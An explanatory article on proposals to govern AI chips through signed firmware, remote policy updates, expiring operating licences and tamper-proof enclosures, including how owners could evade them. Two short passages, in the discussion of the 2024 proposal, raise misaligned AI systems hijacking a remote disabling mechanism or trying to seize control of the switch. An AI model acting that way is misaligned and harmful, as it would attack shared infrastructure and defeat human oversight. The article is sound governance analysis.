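# Remote policy updates and remote shutdown for AI chips: how they would work and what could go wrong

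## AI accelerators, their firmware and the proposal to control their use remotely

Remote policy updates and remote shutdown are proposed ways of controlling AI chips after sale. With a remote policy update, a regulator or chipmaker would change the rules on what a chip may do by issuing new firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. With remote shutdown, the regulator or chipmaker would stop or slow a chip whose owner broke the rules, without sending anyone to the building. Both ideas belong to compute governance, the regulation of AI through control of computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects and very few companies can make the advanced ones.

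### The chip and its firmware

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which engineers first designed for drawing images and AI researchers adopted for training neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre parts, which they estimate made up under 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together. A rule confined to this hardware would not affect phones and laptops, which is a large part of its appeal.

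NVIDIA's H100 is a useful example because outsiders have studied how it starts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process from open-source drivers, intercepted messages, patents and a forum post, since NVIDIA publishes only an outline. Besides its arithmetic units, the H100 contains several small control processors. One checks firmware before it runs, another sets up the GPU and manages its resources, and a third handles keys and secure data transfer for customers who want to hide their data from whoever operates the machine. All of these run firmware, some of which comes with NVIDIA's ordinary driver releases, so an owner who installs a new driver may also be changing the chip's firmware.

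An accelerator's arithmetic units cannot start without its firmware, so the firmware is an obvious place to put a rule about what the chip may do.

### How an ordinary update reaches a chip

Suppose a university laboratory owns one DGX H100, an NVIDIA server with eight H100s. The server runs firmware release 26.03.2, and the laboratory wants to install release 26.07.2.

NVIDIA's engineers write the new firmware and sign it. They compute a hash of the file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit) and combine it with a secret key, a number that only NVIDIA holds. If F is the firmware and H(F) its hash, the signature is s = Sign(secret key, H(F)). Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, H(F), s) to check whether the file is exactly the one NVIDIA signed. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

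According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the laboratory's administrator downloads the firmware package from a customer portal and needs the address, user name and password of the server's management controller (BMC), a small separate computer through which operators control the server and update its firmware. The administrator sends the package to that controller or installs it from the server's own operating system. In the procedure described in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, the controller updates the parts of the GPU tray in parallel: the GPUs' start-up firmware, the switches that connect the GPUs, and several supporting chips. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists a duration of 11 minutes and 11 seconds for this update between two particular releases. The new firmware takes effect only after the administrator cuts and restores power. A few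 components need a fuller power cut, which can mean unplugging the server.

In this sequence, NVIDIA only publishes a package, and the customer decides whether and when to install it. NVIDIA's manual for the newer Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin servers describes much the same process.

When the laboratory's server restarts, a check called secure boot lets a chip run only firmware signed by an accepted key. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100's process, permanent code inside the chip verifies the first piece of firmware, as does a separate security chip on the board if the server has one. Each verified piece then checks the signature on the next before handing over control. If someone had tampered with the laboratory's package in transit, a check would fail and the altered code would not run.

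A chip needs a fixed reference for checking firmware signatures. *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance's open specification for a security block inside data-centre chips, including GPUs, shows one way to provide it. During manufacture, the maker programs hashes of its accepted public keys into fuses, which cannot be reset once written. The firmware file carries the full public key. At each boot, the security block compares the key's hash with the fuses and then verifies the signature. If a key leaks, the maker can revoke it and move to the next one. Caliptra also provides for two signatures of equal standing, one from the manufacturer to vouch that the firmware is genuine and one from the owner to authorise the update. A policy update would be hard to compel under this arrangement, because the owner could withhold the second signature.

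Old firmware keeps its valid signature even if researchers later find a security hole in it. An attacker, or an owner who dislikes the new version, could therefore reinstall NVIDIA's release 26.03.2, for example, and pass secure boot. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only rise and makes the chip refuse firmware older than a set version. NVIDIA documents such a counter, which it calls "ratcheting", for its vehicle computers. NVIDIA burns one set of fuses on the production line, the equipment maker has a second set, and the sum of the two gives the ratchet level for NVIDIA's own software. Data-centre GPUs have at least one comparable limit. In its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, NVIDIA warns customers using its Secure AI feature that, from firmware 1.8.0 onward on the H100's generation, it does not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This warning is weaker evidence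 than a documented fuse and does not by itself establish that a counter enforces the limit. Remote policy updates need rollback protection because without it an owner could avoid any stricter rule by reinstalling older firmware.

The last piece is attestation, a signed report of a chip's identity and firmware. Suppose a hospital wants proof that the H100 in the laboratory's server is genuine and unmodified before processing patient records on it. NVIDIA burned a unique secret into the chip at manufacture. At start-up, the chip derives a key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing a hash of a component or setting. The hospital's software traces the chip's certificates back to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA server whether any have been revoked, and compares the reported hashes with the expected ones, which it fetches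 from another NVIDIA service. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in its expected state.

This kind of attestation identifies a chip and its firmware, but it does not reveal whether the chip is being used for weather forecasting or weapons research. Customers currently use the attestation report to decide whether to trust a machine. The governance proposals would send the same report to a regulator.

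### The 2024 proposal

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published on 8 January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked whether changes to export rules could be delivered as software updates backed by secure hardware. It sketched a security module on every high-end AI chip that would block the chip unless its firmware was current and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current too. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down. CNAS was fairly optimistic, noting that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sold chips with many of the needed features and estimating that the remaining work would take 18 months to 4 years. It also conceded that commercial versions of these features do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. An owner trying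 to escape export controls may be such an attacker.

Sastry and colleagues published five weeks later, on 14 February. The paper has nineteen authors, from OpenAI, Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere, and remote enforcement takes up only a few paragraphs of it, as one of four sketches of how computing power might help enforce rules. (The others would limit the connections between chips, require several parties to approve a large training run, and have cloud companies restrict their customers' use.)

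The proposal's worked example is export control. Current controls are based on who receives a chip, because governments cannot reliably see what the recipient does with it. This leads to broad bans that also block harmless research. Under a "digitized" control, a specialised co-processor on the chip would hold a cryptographically signed certificate. The rules, called a "use-case policy", could be changed through remote firmware updates. The regulator would periodically renew the authorisation, while the chip producer could administer it. If the licence expired or proved illegitimate, the chip would stop working or lose performance.

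Cloud companies already run software that enforces rules on a data centre. Sastry and colleagues say that building enforcement into hardware would make it harder to tamper with and keep it with the chip, so a smuggled H100 would still carry it. They also hope it would let a regulator restrict one kind of workload, such as training above a certain size, without affecting the chip's other work. They note that chipmakers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service, which has no obvious connection to preventing catastrophe.

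On delivery, the paper says only "delivered remotely", but the laboratory's administrator downloads packages by hand and can decline to do so. The paper also doesn't explain how a chip would recognise a forbidden workload. It acknowledges omitting many of the security and engineering details, calls technically enabled enforcement "highly speculative", and describes its feasibility and robustness as unproven. It offers the mechanisms as directions for investigation, and its authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

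The authors warn that any addition to a chip is likely to bring new security risks. Malicious actors or misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, could use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure. They expect such an attack could cause large financial losses and in some scenarios endanger human safety. They cite a 2010 paper on electricity grids by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, *Who Controls the off Switch?*, so the worry is older than the present AI boom. They also fear abuse of power. Companies might capture the regulator, and central control over an increasingly important resource might help a government suppress dissent.

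They therefore conclude that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a narrow set of cases, such as those where fast enforcement is particularly valuable. But if the feared harm comes from a capable, misaligned AI system, the circumstances that would justify installing the switch are also those in which such a system might try to take control of it.

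Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, still described enforcement embedded in hardware as largely theoretical. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a chip-design paper, cited recent surveys that likewise found most enforcement ideas were still policy proposals that an engineer could not yet build from.

Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* described the idea as "kill switches", and PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* used the phrase in its headline. Sastry and colleagues had already used the term in their own chapter on risks. The headlines left out the caution of the University of Cambridge's (2024) announcement, which called the suggestions "exploratory". Tom's Hardware also raised two sensible objections, that a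 criminal who gained control of the switch could disable legitimate users, and that outside parties may have no connection to the hardware.

Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024) compared the proposal for remote control of AI chips with Intel On Demand, a subscription through which customers turn on extra features of a server chip. The comparison shows that chipmakers can sell hardware whose functions depend on a permission. It shows little about how such controls would hold up against users who try to defeat them, because Intel's customers want to receive the permission. By September 2026 the term "kill switch" was being used even more broadly, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applied it to emergency brakes on AI systems in general.

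### Changing a rule, letting a permission lapse, sending a stop command

The term "kill switch" covers three different acts. Each requires something different from the authority and leaves the chip's owner different ways to get around it. Suppose a regulator decides that the laboratory in the earlier example may no longer use its H100s to train models above a certain size.

The regulator could lower the limit through new firmware, which would leave the chips' other functions unchanged. At present, though, the new limit would take effect only once the laboratory installed the firmware. Rollback protection would not help, because it stops an owner from returning to an earlier version but does not make the owner install a new one.

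A regulator can stop or slow chips without sending them a message by letting their operating licence expire. If the licence runs to 30 June and the regulator declines to renew it, the chips stop or slow on 1 July, even if the laboratory has unplugged the network cable. Any other failure to renew the licence, such as a broken licence server on 30 June, would have the same effect as a deliberate refusal. Expiry can also take time, since a chip with three months left on its licence can keep running for those three months.

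A stop command, which is what "kill switch" brings to mind, is a signed message telling the chip to halt immediately. It is the weakest of the three against a determined owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for chips with built-in rule enforcement, explains in a footnote that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block any stop signal, so refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. A forged stop command could still halt the chips of honest owners who leave the connection open.

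In the mechanism Sastry and colleagues describe, a firmware update changes the policy, and a chip stops when its licence expires. The mechanism has no separate stop command, although readers could easily infer one from the references to "disabling" chips. CNAS's version links policy updates and shutdown more closely, because its security module requires current firmware as well as a valid licence. Under that design, a laboratory could still decline a regulator's new rule until the module required the update, but after that its H100s would not run without it.

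## What a use policy could say and how a chip would apply it

A use policy can refer only to things that a chip, or a device attached to it, can measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which relies on a RAND study, the H100, the chip in the earlier laboratory example, already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and power draw. It also counts traffic over NVLink, its fast connection to other GPUs, and over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server. Each chip can prove its identity with its attestation key. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a design memo, proposes adding a tamper-protected clock and, optionally, a way to determine the chip's location.

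NVIDIA built the counters for debugging. Firmware can read them, but nobody designed them to resist an owner who wants a false reading.

### Rules that fit the measurements, and one that does not

A cap on computation looks like the easiest rule to write. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. If chip i contributes c_i operations to a training run on N chips, the total is C = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N, and the rule is C ≤ L for some limit L. Each chip can count its own c_i, but that count alone doesn't give it the total.

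Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible round figure for an H100. Together they would perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days, or 10^21 per chip. A chip running weather forecasts for the same 29 days could also perform 10^21. A per-chip limit low enough to stop the training run would therefore stop the forecasts too.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest attaching a signed "receipt" to every intermediate result that chips exchange during training. The receipt states how many operations went into that result. Suppose one chip combines a result that cost 6 × 10^24 operations with another that cost 5 × 10^24, and the two have no earlier work in common. The new receipt would read 1.1 × 10^25, so under a 10^25 limit the chip would block the combination. (If the results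 did share earlier work, the chip would have to avoid counting it twice.)

The paper acknowledges that a developer could hide computation in what is supposedly training data, for example by training a large model on unmonitored chips and then using its answers to teach a smaller one. The paper also describes a problem with "mixture of experts" systems, which send each input to one or more of several separately trained networks. A chip training one of these networks has no straightforward way to detect that the others exist.

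A policy could also try to distinguish AI training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic and memory activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in a setting where nobody was trying to hide it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a developer could add pointless calculations to blur the pattern. Researchers have not systematically tested classifiers against such tricks.

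To apply a rule about countries, a chip needs evidence of its location. One method is to measure signal delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. If the round trip takes t seconds and the speed of light is c, the chip is at most d = ct/2 from the server. A reply to a London server within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres, a circle that also includes Paris and Amsterdam, so the regulator would need more servers to narrow it down. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the method would need "several dozen" servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

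A rule about a named user needs evidence from outside the chip, because the chip can prove only its own identity. The policy could contain a hospital's public key, for example, and allow only jobs signed with the matching secret key. A valid signature would show that someone had used the hospital's key but not who, and the hospital could lend the key to someone else.

A chip's counters can't enforce a rule such as "no weapons research", because they don't measure purpose. A model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins performs the same multiplications whether its user wants a medicine or a poison. A regulator could instead ban particular data files by their hashes or require a test of the finished model's abilities, though changing one character in a file changes its hash and so evades the ban, and a test of abilities reveals little about what the user intends. O'Gara and colleagues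 list checking datasets for weapons-related material among the things hardware might one day verify. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that such detailed checks are currently impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. For now, a regulator worried about weapons would have to vet users or inspect their work.

### One policy update, step by step

Suppose the laboratory's eight H100s had firmware that could apply a use policy, which they do not have today. Version 7 of the policy allows 10^23 operations per training run, and the regulator wants to lower this to 10^22. At the rate assumed above, the eight chips would need about a year to reach the old limit and 36 days to reach the new one. The new policy file might look like this:

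```
policy version:             8
applies to chips:           LAB-0417 to LAB-0424
max operations per run:     1e22
minimum firmware release:   26.07.2
expires:                    2027-03-31
signature:                  regulator's signature over the lines above
```

The regulator's staff write the file, sign it the way NVIDIA signs firmware, and publish it. The laboratory's administrator downloads it and passes it to the server's management controller, which forwards it to the chips.

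Each chip checks that the signature matches the regulator's public key, that its own identifier is on the list, that its firmware is recent enough, that 8 is higher than its current version number, and that the expiry date has not passed. If any check fails, the chip stays on version 7. Otherwise, it stores version 8, and rollback protection prevents a return to version 7.

From then on, the firmware compares the total on each receipt with 10^22. A job that had already used 3 × 10^22 operations when the file arrived was legal when it began, but this simple comparison would stop it immediately, possibly wasting weeks of work. The policy would need another line to specify whether the limit applies to jobs already running. Once version 8 is in force, the chips can include the version number in their attestation reports, which the laboratory can send to the regulator as proof.

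None of this requires an internet connection. At an air-gapped site, one with no network link to the outside, staff could carry the file in on a memory stick. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so policies can enter without data leaking out. The chip would still need a trustworthy clock to apply the expiry date. A counter of working cycles could replace the clock, but an owner could then save up permitted time by leaving chips idle. A location rule would work poorly at such a site, because measuring signal delay requires a live exchange with outside servers.

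The laboratory might also not install version 8. Petrie and colleagues say that this is harmless if the chips only report which rules they follow, because the report would show version 7. But skipping the update defeats a policy meant to bind everyone. They propose that the chip's operating licence state a minimum policy version, so that the laboratory could ignore version 8 only until its next renewal. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but give operators more work. They also consider a gentler approach, in which up-to-date chips would not exchange data with outdated ones, but doubt that the incentive would be strong enough.

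### Sending a new number and sending new code

Version 8 is a data file that supplies the value of X for a rule already in the chip's firmware, "block a run when its total exceeds X". The sender can change only the settings that the firmware offers, but this can still give it considerable power. A regulator could end all AI training on those chips by setting X to zero, but it could not use the file to start collecting users' names if the firmware had no function for doing so.

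If the regulator sends new code instead, that code replaces the instructions that interpret the file. Whoever signs the code can change what the chip measures, reports and blocks. The code could also change who may approve the next update. Petrie and Aarne (2025) deliberately allow this in their design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An owner who accepts new code therefore has much less assurance about what future policies may require.

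Code is also harder to check. The laboratory's administrator can read the six lines of version 8 in a minute and see what has changed. To check new firmware, someone has to examine the source code and confirm that the signed file was built from it.

The argument for letting updates change code as well as numbers is that regulators cannot foresee every rule they will need. If developers start evading the compute cap with mixture-of-experts systems, lowering X may hurt honest users more than evaders, and a better method of counting would require new code. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require approval from different parties. A regulator could then change numbers routinely while making code changes rarer and harder to approve, which seems sensible.

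### The FlexHEG design

The most developed proposal for replaceable rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which the memo and both Petrie papers describe. It puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler computer called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt, sign or block them. In the strictest version, the AI chip can run only instructions that the guarantee processor has marked as permitted.

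This separation addresses the weakness of NVIDIA's counters, which is that they may be wrong and an auditor cannot easily verify what happens inside a proprietary GPU. Petrie and colleagues say that the guarantee processor could at least rely on its own clock and the traffic it handles itself. They would publish its design and code for outsiders to inspect, and owners could compile the firmware themselves.

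The enclosure protects against physical tampering by the chip's owner. A fine mesh of conductors runs through its walls, and a sensor measures the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through, the readings change, and the device erases its secret keys and blows a large number of tiny fuses inside the AI chip, ruining it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the server is off. IBM already sells small security processors in enclosures of this type, but an H100 gives off far more heat than those processors. Petrie and colleagues calculate that moving 700 watts through two centimetres of copper would require a temperature difference of 42 °C across the metal. They think engineers can solve the cooling problem, possibly with liquid cooling inside the enclosure.

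*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would also allow several AI chips to share one enclosure. That should be quicker to design, but a technician would then have to open a protected enclosure to replace one failed GPU, and an attacker who defeated one enclosure would gain several chips.

FlexHEG changes its rules by giving the guarantee processor new firmware, which is the more powerful kind of update. The processor accepts the firmware only if enough members of a set group have signed it, and it could block the AI chip if the owner fails to install an update every three months or so. The designers recognise that this could force owners to accept ever harsher rules, so they propose that an owner could always return to one permanently approved version with a single basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. This exception to rollback protection helps only if the chip is still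 useful under the basic version. The laboratory's eight H100s probably would be, but a company with 100,000 chips would lose most of their value for large-scale training.

Automatic enforcement also makes the rules much harder to write. A developer who only has to prove that a particular run was acceptable can arrange the run to make the proof easy. But if the processor must make the decision, Petrie and colleagues explain, the regulator has to supply a program that can judge any possible workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes FlexHEG's designers as conceding that their original vision of fully automatic checking is "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see it as a violation of sovereignty.

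The August 2024 memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A forum post, *can hardware save us from software*, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. In the same month, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, two funders of work on AI risk. The post also reports that no FlexHEG projects were active when it was written. Petrie and colleagues had described a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 and said it was not intended to fully meet their security requirements. Such a demonstration can show that the parts work together, but it is harder to show that the enclosure can resist attack by a well-equipped laboratory.

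### Limiting traffic outside an approved group

A rule limiting how fast chips can communicate avoids much of the difficulty of judging workloads. The chips that train a leading model normally exchange data constantly, so a regulator could let chips communicate quickly within a small group and only slowly with everything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces one version of this rule to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That version would allow less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100's NVLink connections carry.

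O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to define the group. With a "fixed set", the maker or assembler authorises particular chips to work together, and they stop working if someone adds another. This makes repairs difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and operators have to replace them. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identities of the chips it communicates with and limits their number, and a regulator can later raise or lower that number. The adjustable cap suits remote policy updates much better, but an attacker could raise the cap with a forged instruction.

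In FlexHEG's version, a user asks several chips to form a cluster. The chips confirm with one another which chips are members, add up their computing speed and accept the cluster only if the total is below a threshold. Data that only the same cluster can decrypt can leave quickly, so the owner can still make backups. Chips in a small enough cluster would be exempt from all other rules, and the laboratory would not have to explain its work to anyone.

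This rule relies on large-scale training needing a lot of communication, and the amount it needs is falling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these runs, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model occupies 20 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second. Sending that much every 38 minutes would take less than 1% of the time, so the proposed cap would hardly slow such a run.

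It is unclear whether these methods can produce models as capable as those from a single large cluster. A lower cap would obstruct them more, but it would also obstruct climate simulations and other scientific work spread over many chips. The same paper found no quantitative study of a threshold that would prevent leading AI training while permitting other large-scale computing, and without one a regulator would be guessing where to set the cap.

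### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already sold chips that slowed down one kind of work. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter on mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people to perform a particular calculation. NVIDIA said its driver detected specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half. The company wanted to keep the cards available for gamers and sell miners a separate product line.

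Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect. Every miner had to run the same published algorithm, which made repeated, scattered reads from a data file of several gigabytes. A miner who changed the calculation enough to hide it would no longer have produced valid results. AI developers can rearrange their calculations far more freely and still get a useful model.

NVIDIA said a secure "handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. In March 2021 the company accidentally removed it on some RTX 3060 systems by releasing a test driver, version 470.05, that contained code meant for internal development. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Signature checks did not block the driver because NVIDIA had signed it. In May the company began shipping cards with a revised limiter that required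 a newer driver, but this did not fix the cards it had already sold.

Miners also found ways around the revised limiter. At first their software recovered only part of the lost speed, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its program could recover all of it on most affected cards. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining, and the limiter lost its purpose. The following month, testers found that a new NVIDIA driver no longer applied the limiter.

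This precedent is discouraging for use policies. NVIDIA controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, had one fixed algorithm to detect, and faced opponents with an ordinary profit motive. Outsiders still claimed a complete bypass after only about fifteen months. NVIDIA may have invested less in the limiter because it was only protecting a sales strategy for consumer cards. A data-centre chip with rollback protection and a dedicated security processor should do better, but the March 2021 mistake shows why the rollback counter would have to cover every component that can switch a rule off, including the driver.

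### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms as of April 2026. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, "near-term" if engineers could build it without new fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it.

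| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records and power to suspend customers | Currently deployable |
| Recognising AI training from usage patterns | Currently deployable with cooperative users; near-term against evasive ones |
| Locating a chip by signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Counting operations on the chip for enforcement | Requires R&D |
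| FlexHEG's verified claims about workloads | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative if built into chips; near-term if applied by outside equipment |

The H100 already counts operations, but operation counting still needs research because the counters aren't protected against the chip's owner. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest option and the weakest against an adversary, and suggests using them first where operators are cooperative. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, made without a formal survey of engineers, and chipmakers may have more advanced unpublished designs.

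New hardware would also take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a mechanism to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for leading AI development. If work began at the end of 2026, that point would come between late 2030 and late 2034. Firmware changes could reach existing chips sooner, but they would depend on the security those chips already have, and the chip designers would have to sign them.

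### Whether cloud companies could do the job instead

Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 proposal, argues in *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024) that software or cloud providers could often do the same job as hardware mechanisms.

This is convincing for rented chips. If the laboratory rented its H100s, the cloud company would know who was paying, how many chips they used and for how long, and it could suspend the account the same day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without examining the customer's code. A regulator could start using these records now, and would avoid the security risks of putting a remote-control mechanism into every chip.

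The laboratory in the example, however, owns its server, so it doesn't use the chips through a cloud company. Cloud customers can also divide their work. The same paper cites a calculation that training BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 each. Providers would have to share information to notice that the jobs belonged together. Cluster-management software could extend some of the cloud company's oversight to privately owned machines. O'Gara and colleagues consider it perhaps the easiest solution for a friendly operator, but they are unsure whether a regulator could require it without leaving cheap ways to tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne add that rival states may not find a company they would all trust with such a close view of their AI work.

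The strongest reply to Heim comes from Sastry and colleagues, who point out that a rule built into a chip still applies after the chip is smuggled, while a cloud company's rules do not. But the rule has to be built in before the chip is smuggled, so this does nothing about H100s that smugglers have already moved. The new owner can also ignore every later policy unless an expiring licence forces an update. A country restriction or an expiry date can work on a single smuggled chip, but a cap on a whole training run needs receipts from every chip involved, and the new owner may have many chips that don't issue them.

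## Shutting chips down: stop commands and expiring licences

An owner or a thief can block a stop command by unplugging the network cable. If someone stole the laboratory's server, the regulator couldn't send a technician instead, because it wouldn't know where the server was. A radio receiver in each chip would add little, since a metal box blocks radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) rules out stop commands because an "off" signal can't be relied on to reach a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

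James Petrie, who also worked on FlexHEG, instead proposes a dead man's switch, which lets a chip work only while it keeps receiving permission. The name comes from the handle that a train driver has to keep holding, because letting go applies the brakes.

Engineers call a device fail-open if it keeps working when it receives no messages from the regulator, and fail-closed if it stops. A chip that shuts down only on a stop command is fail-open, so its owner can keep it running by disconnecting it. An expiring licence makes a chip fail-closed, because a disconnected chip can't receive its next licence and stops when the current one runs out. Making a stop-command chip halt whenever it loses contact with the regulator would amount to licensing it, since the chip would then need regular messages to keep working.

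Honest owners pay for this, because a crashed licence server stops their chips just as a refusal would.

### A licence measured in clock cycles

CNAS compared an operating licence to the product key that unlocks commercial software. Ten days later, in January 2024, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND Corporation working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, examined a similar scheme called "offline licensing", in which the chip checks the licence itself and so needs no live connection. Both reports were broad overviews. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) then worked out the simplest version he could, which a chipmaker might deliver as a firmware update to chips it had already sold.

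For one of the laboratory's chips, a licence of this kind might look like this:

```
chip:            LAB-0417
licence number:  12
allowance:       1,000,000,000,000,000 clock cycles
signature:       regulator's signature over the lines above
```

A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. The allowance of 10^15 cycles comes from Petrie's sample licence. At an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the allowance lasts 10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days. A chip running at 2 GHz would use it up in 5.8 days.

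The meter could count something other than clock cycles. Kulp and colleagues' list of options, which O'Gara and colleagues reproduce, includes energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to and from memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use and every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so firmware could compare them to detect tampering. Petrie's licence only has to turn a chip on or off, so the firmware doesn't need to distinguish weather forecasting from training a language model.

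When the laboratory switches the server on, each chip first goes through secure boot. The firmware then looks in local storage for a licence and checks four things. The chip's identifier must match the one in the licence, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible figure (not negative, for example). The licence's signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If an owner swapped in a different key, this would invalidate the chipmaker's signature on the firmware, and the chip would fail secure boot.

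If licence 12 passes, the firmware permanently records it as used, adds 10^15 cycles to a meter, and lets the chip run normally. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for licence 13. If there is none, the firmware displays an error message that more licences are needed, and the chip does no computation until a valid one arrives. A forecast in progress would stop. Petrie suggests that chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, although an owner could also stockpile them in case new ones are refused.

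Petrie would keep the permanent record of used licences in fuses that nobody can reset, like those used for rollback protection. If the chip kept the record in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory's contents, use a licence, and then restore the earlier copy. Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused fuses.

Fifty spare fuses may be too few for his sample licence. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip that runs continuously for five years on 6.8-day licences needs about 268 of them. With only 50, each licence would have to last more than five weeks. Restarts would use up fuses faster, because in this version a chip loses the rest of its allowance when the power goes off and has to start a new licence. Installing new firmware also requires a power cut, so the laboratory would lose whatever remained of eight licences with each policy update delivered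 as firmware.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without suitable memory. At every start, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign a reply that fits only that request. Old replies would not work again, so the chip would not need to keep a record of them. The drawback is that the owner would have to contact the regulator before each restart.

### Whether existing chips could run it

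Petrie lists the hardware features that would make the obvious attacks difficult:

| Feature | What it is for | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops an owner from running altered or older firmware that has no licence check | High |
| Memory that an attacker cannot easily change | Records used licences and holds the chip's identity | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at each start |
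| Attestation of the rollback counter and licence use | Shows the regulator that the old firmware no longer runs and that the owner is not saving up licences | Medium |
| Several usage meters | Exposes tampering when their readings disagree | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals an attack at an inspection, or destroys the chip during one | Medium |

Petrie concludes that the H100 probably has both features in the "high" rows. He quotes NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the chip, which mentions secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. The brief is better evidence of rollback protection than the firmware warning described earlier. Rollback protection needs protected memory for its counter, and Petrie reasons that the same memory might record licences.

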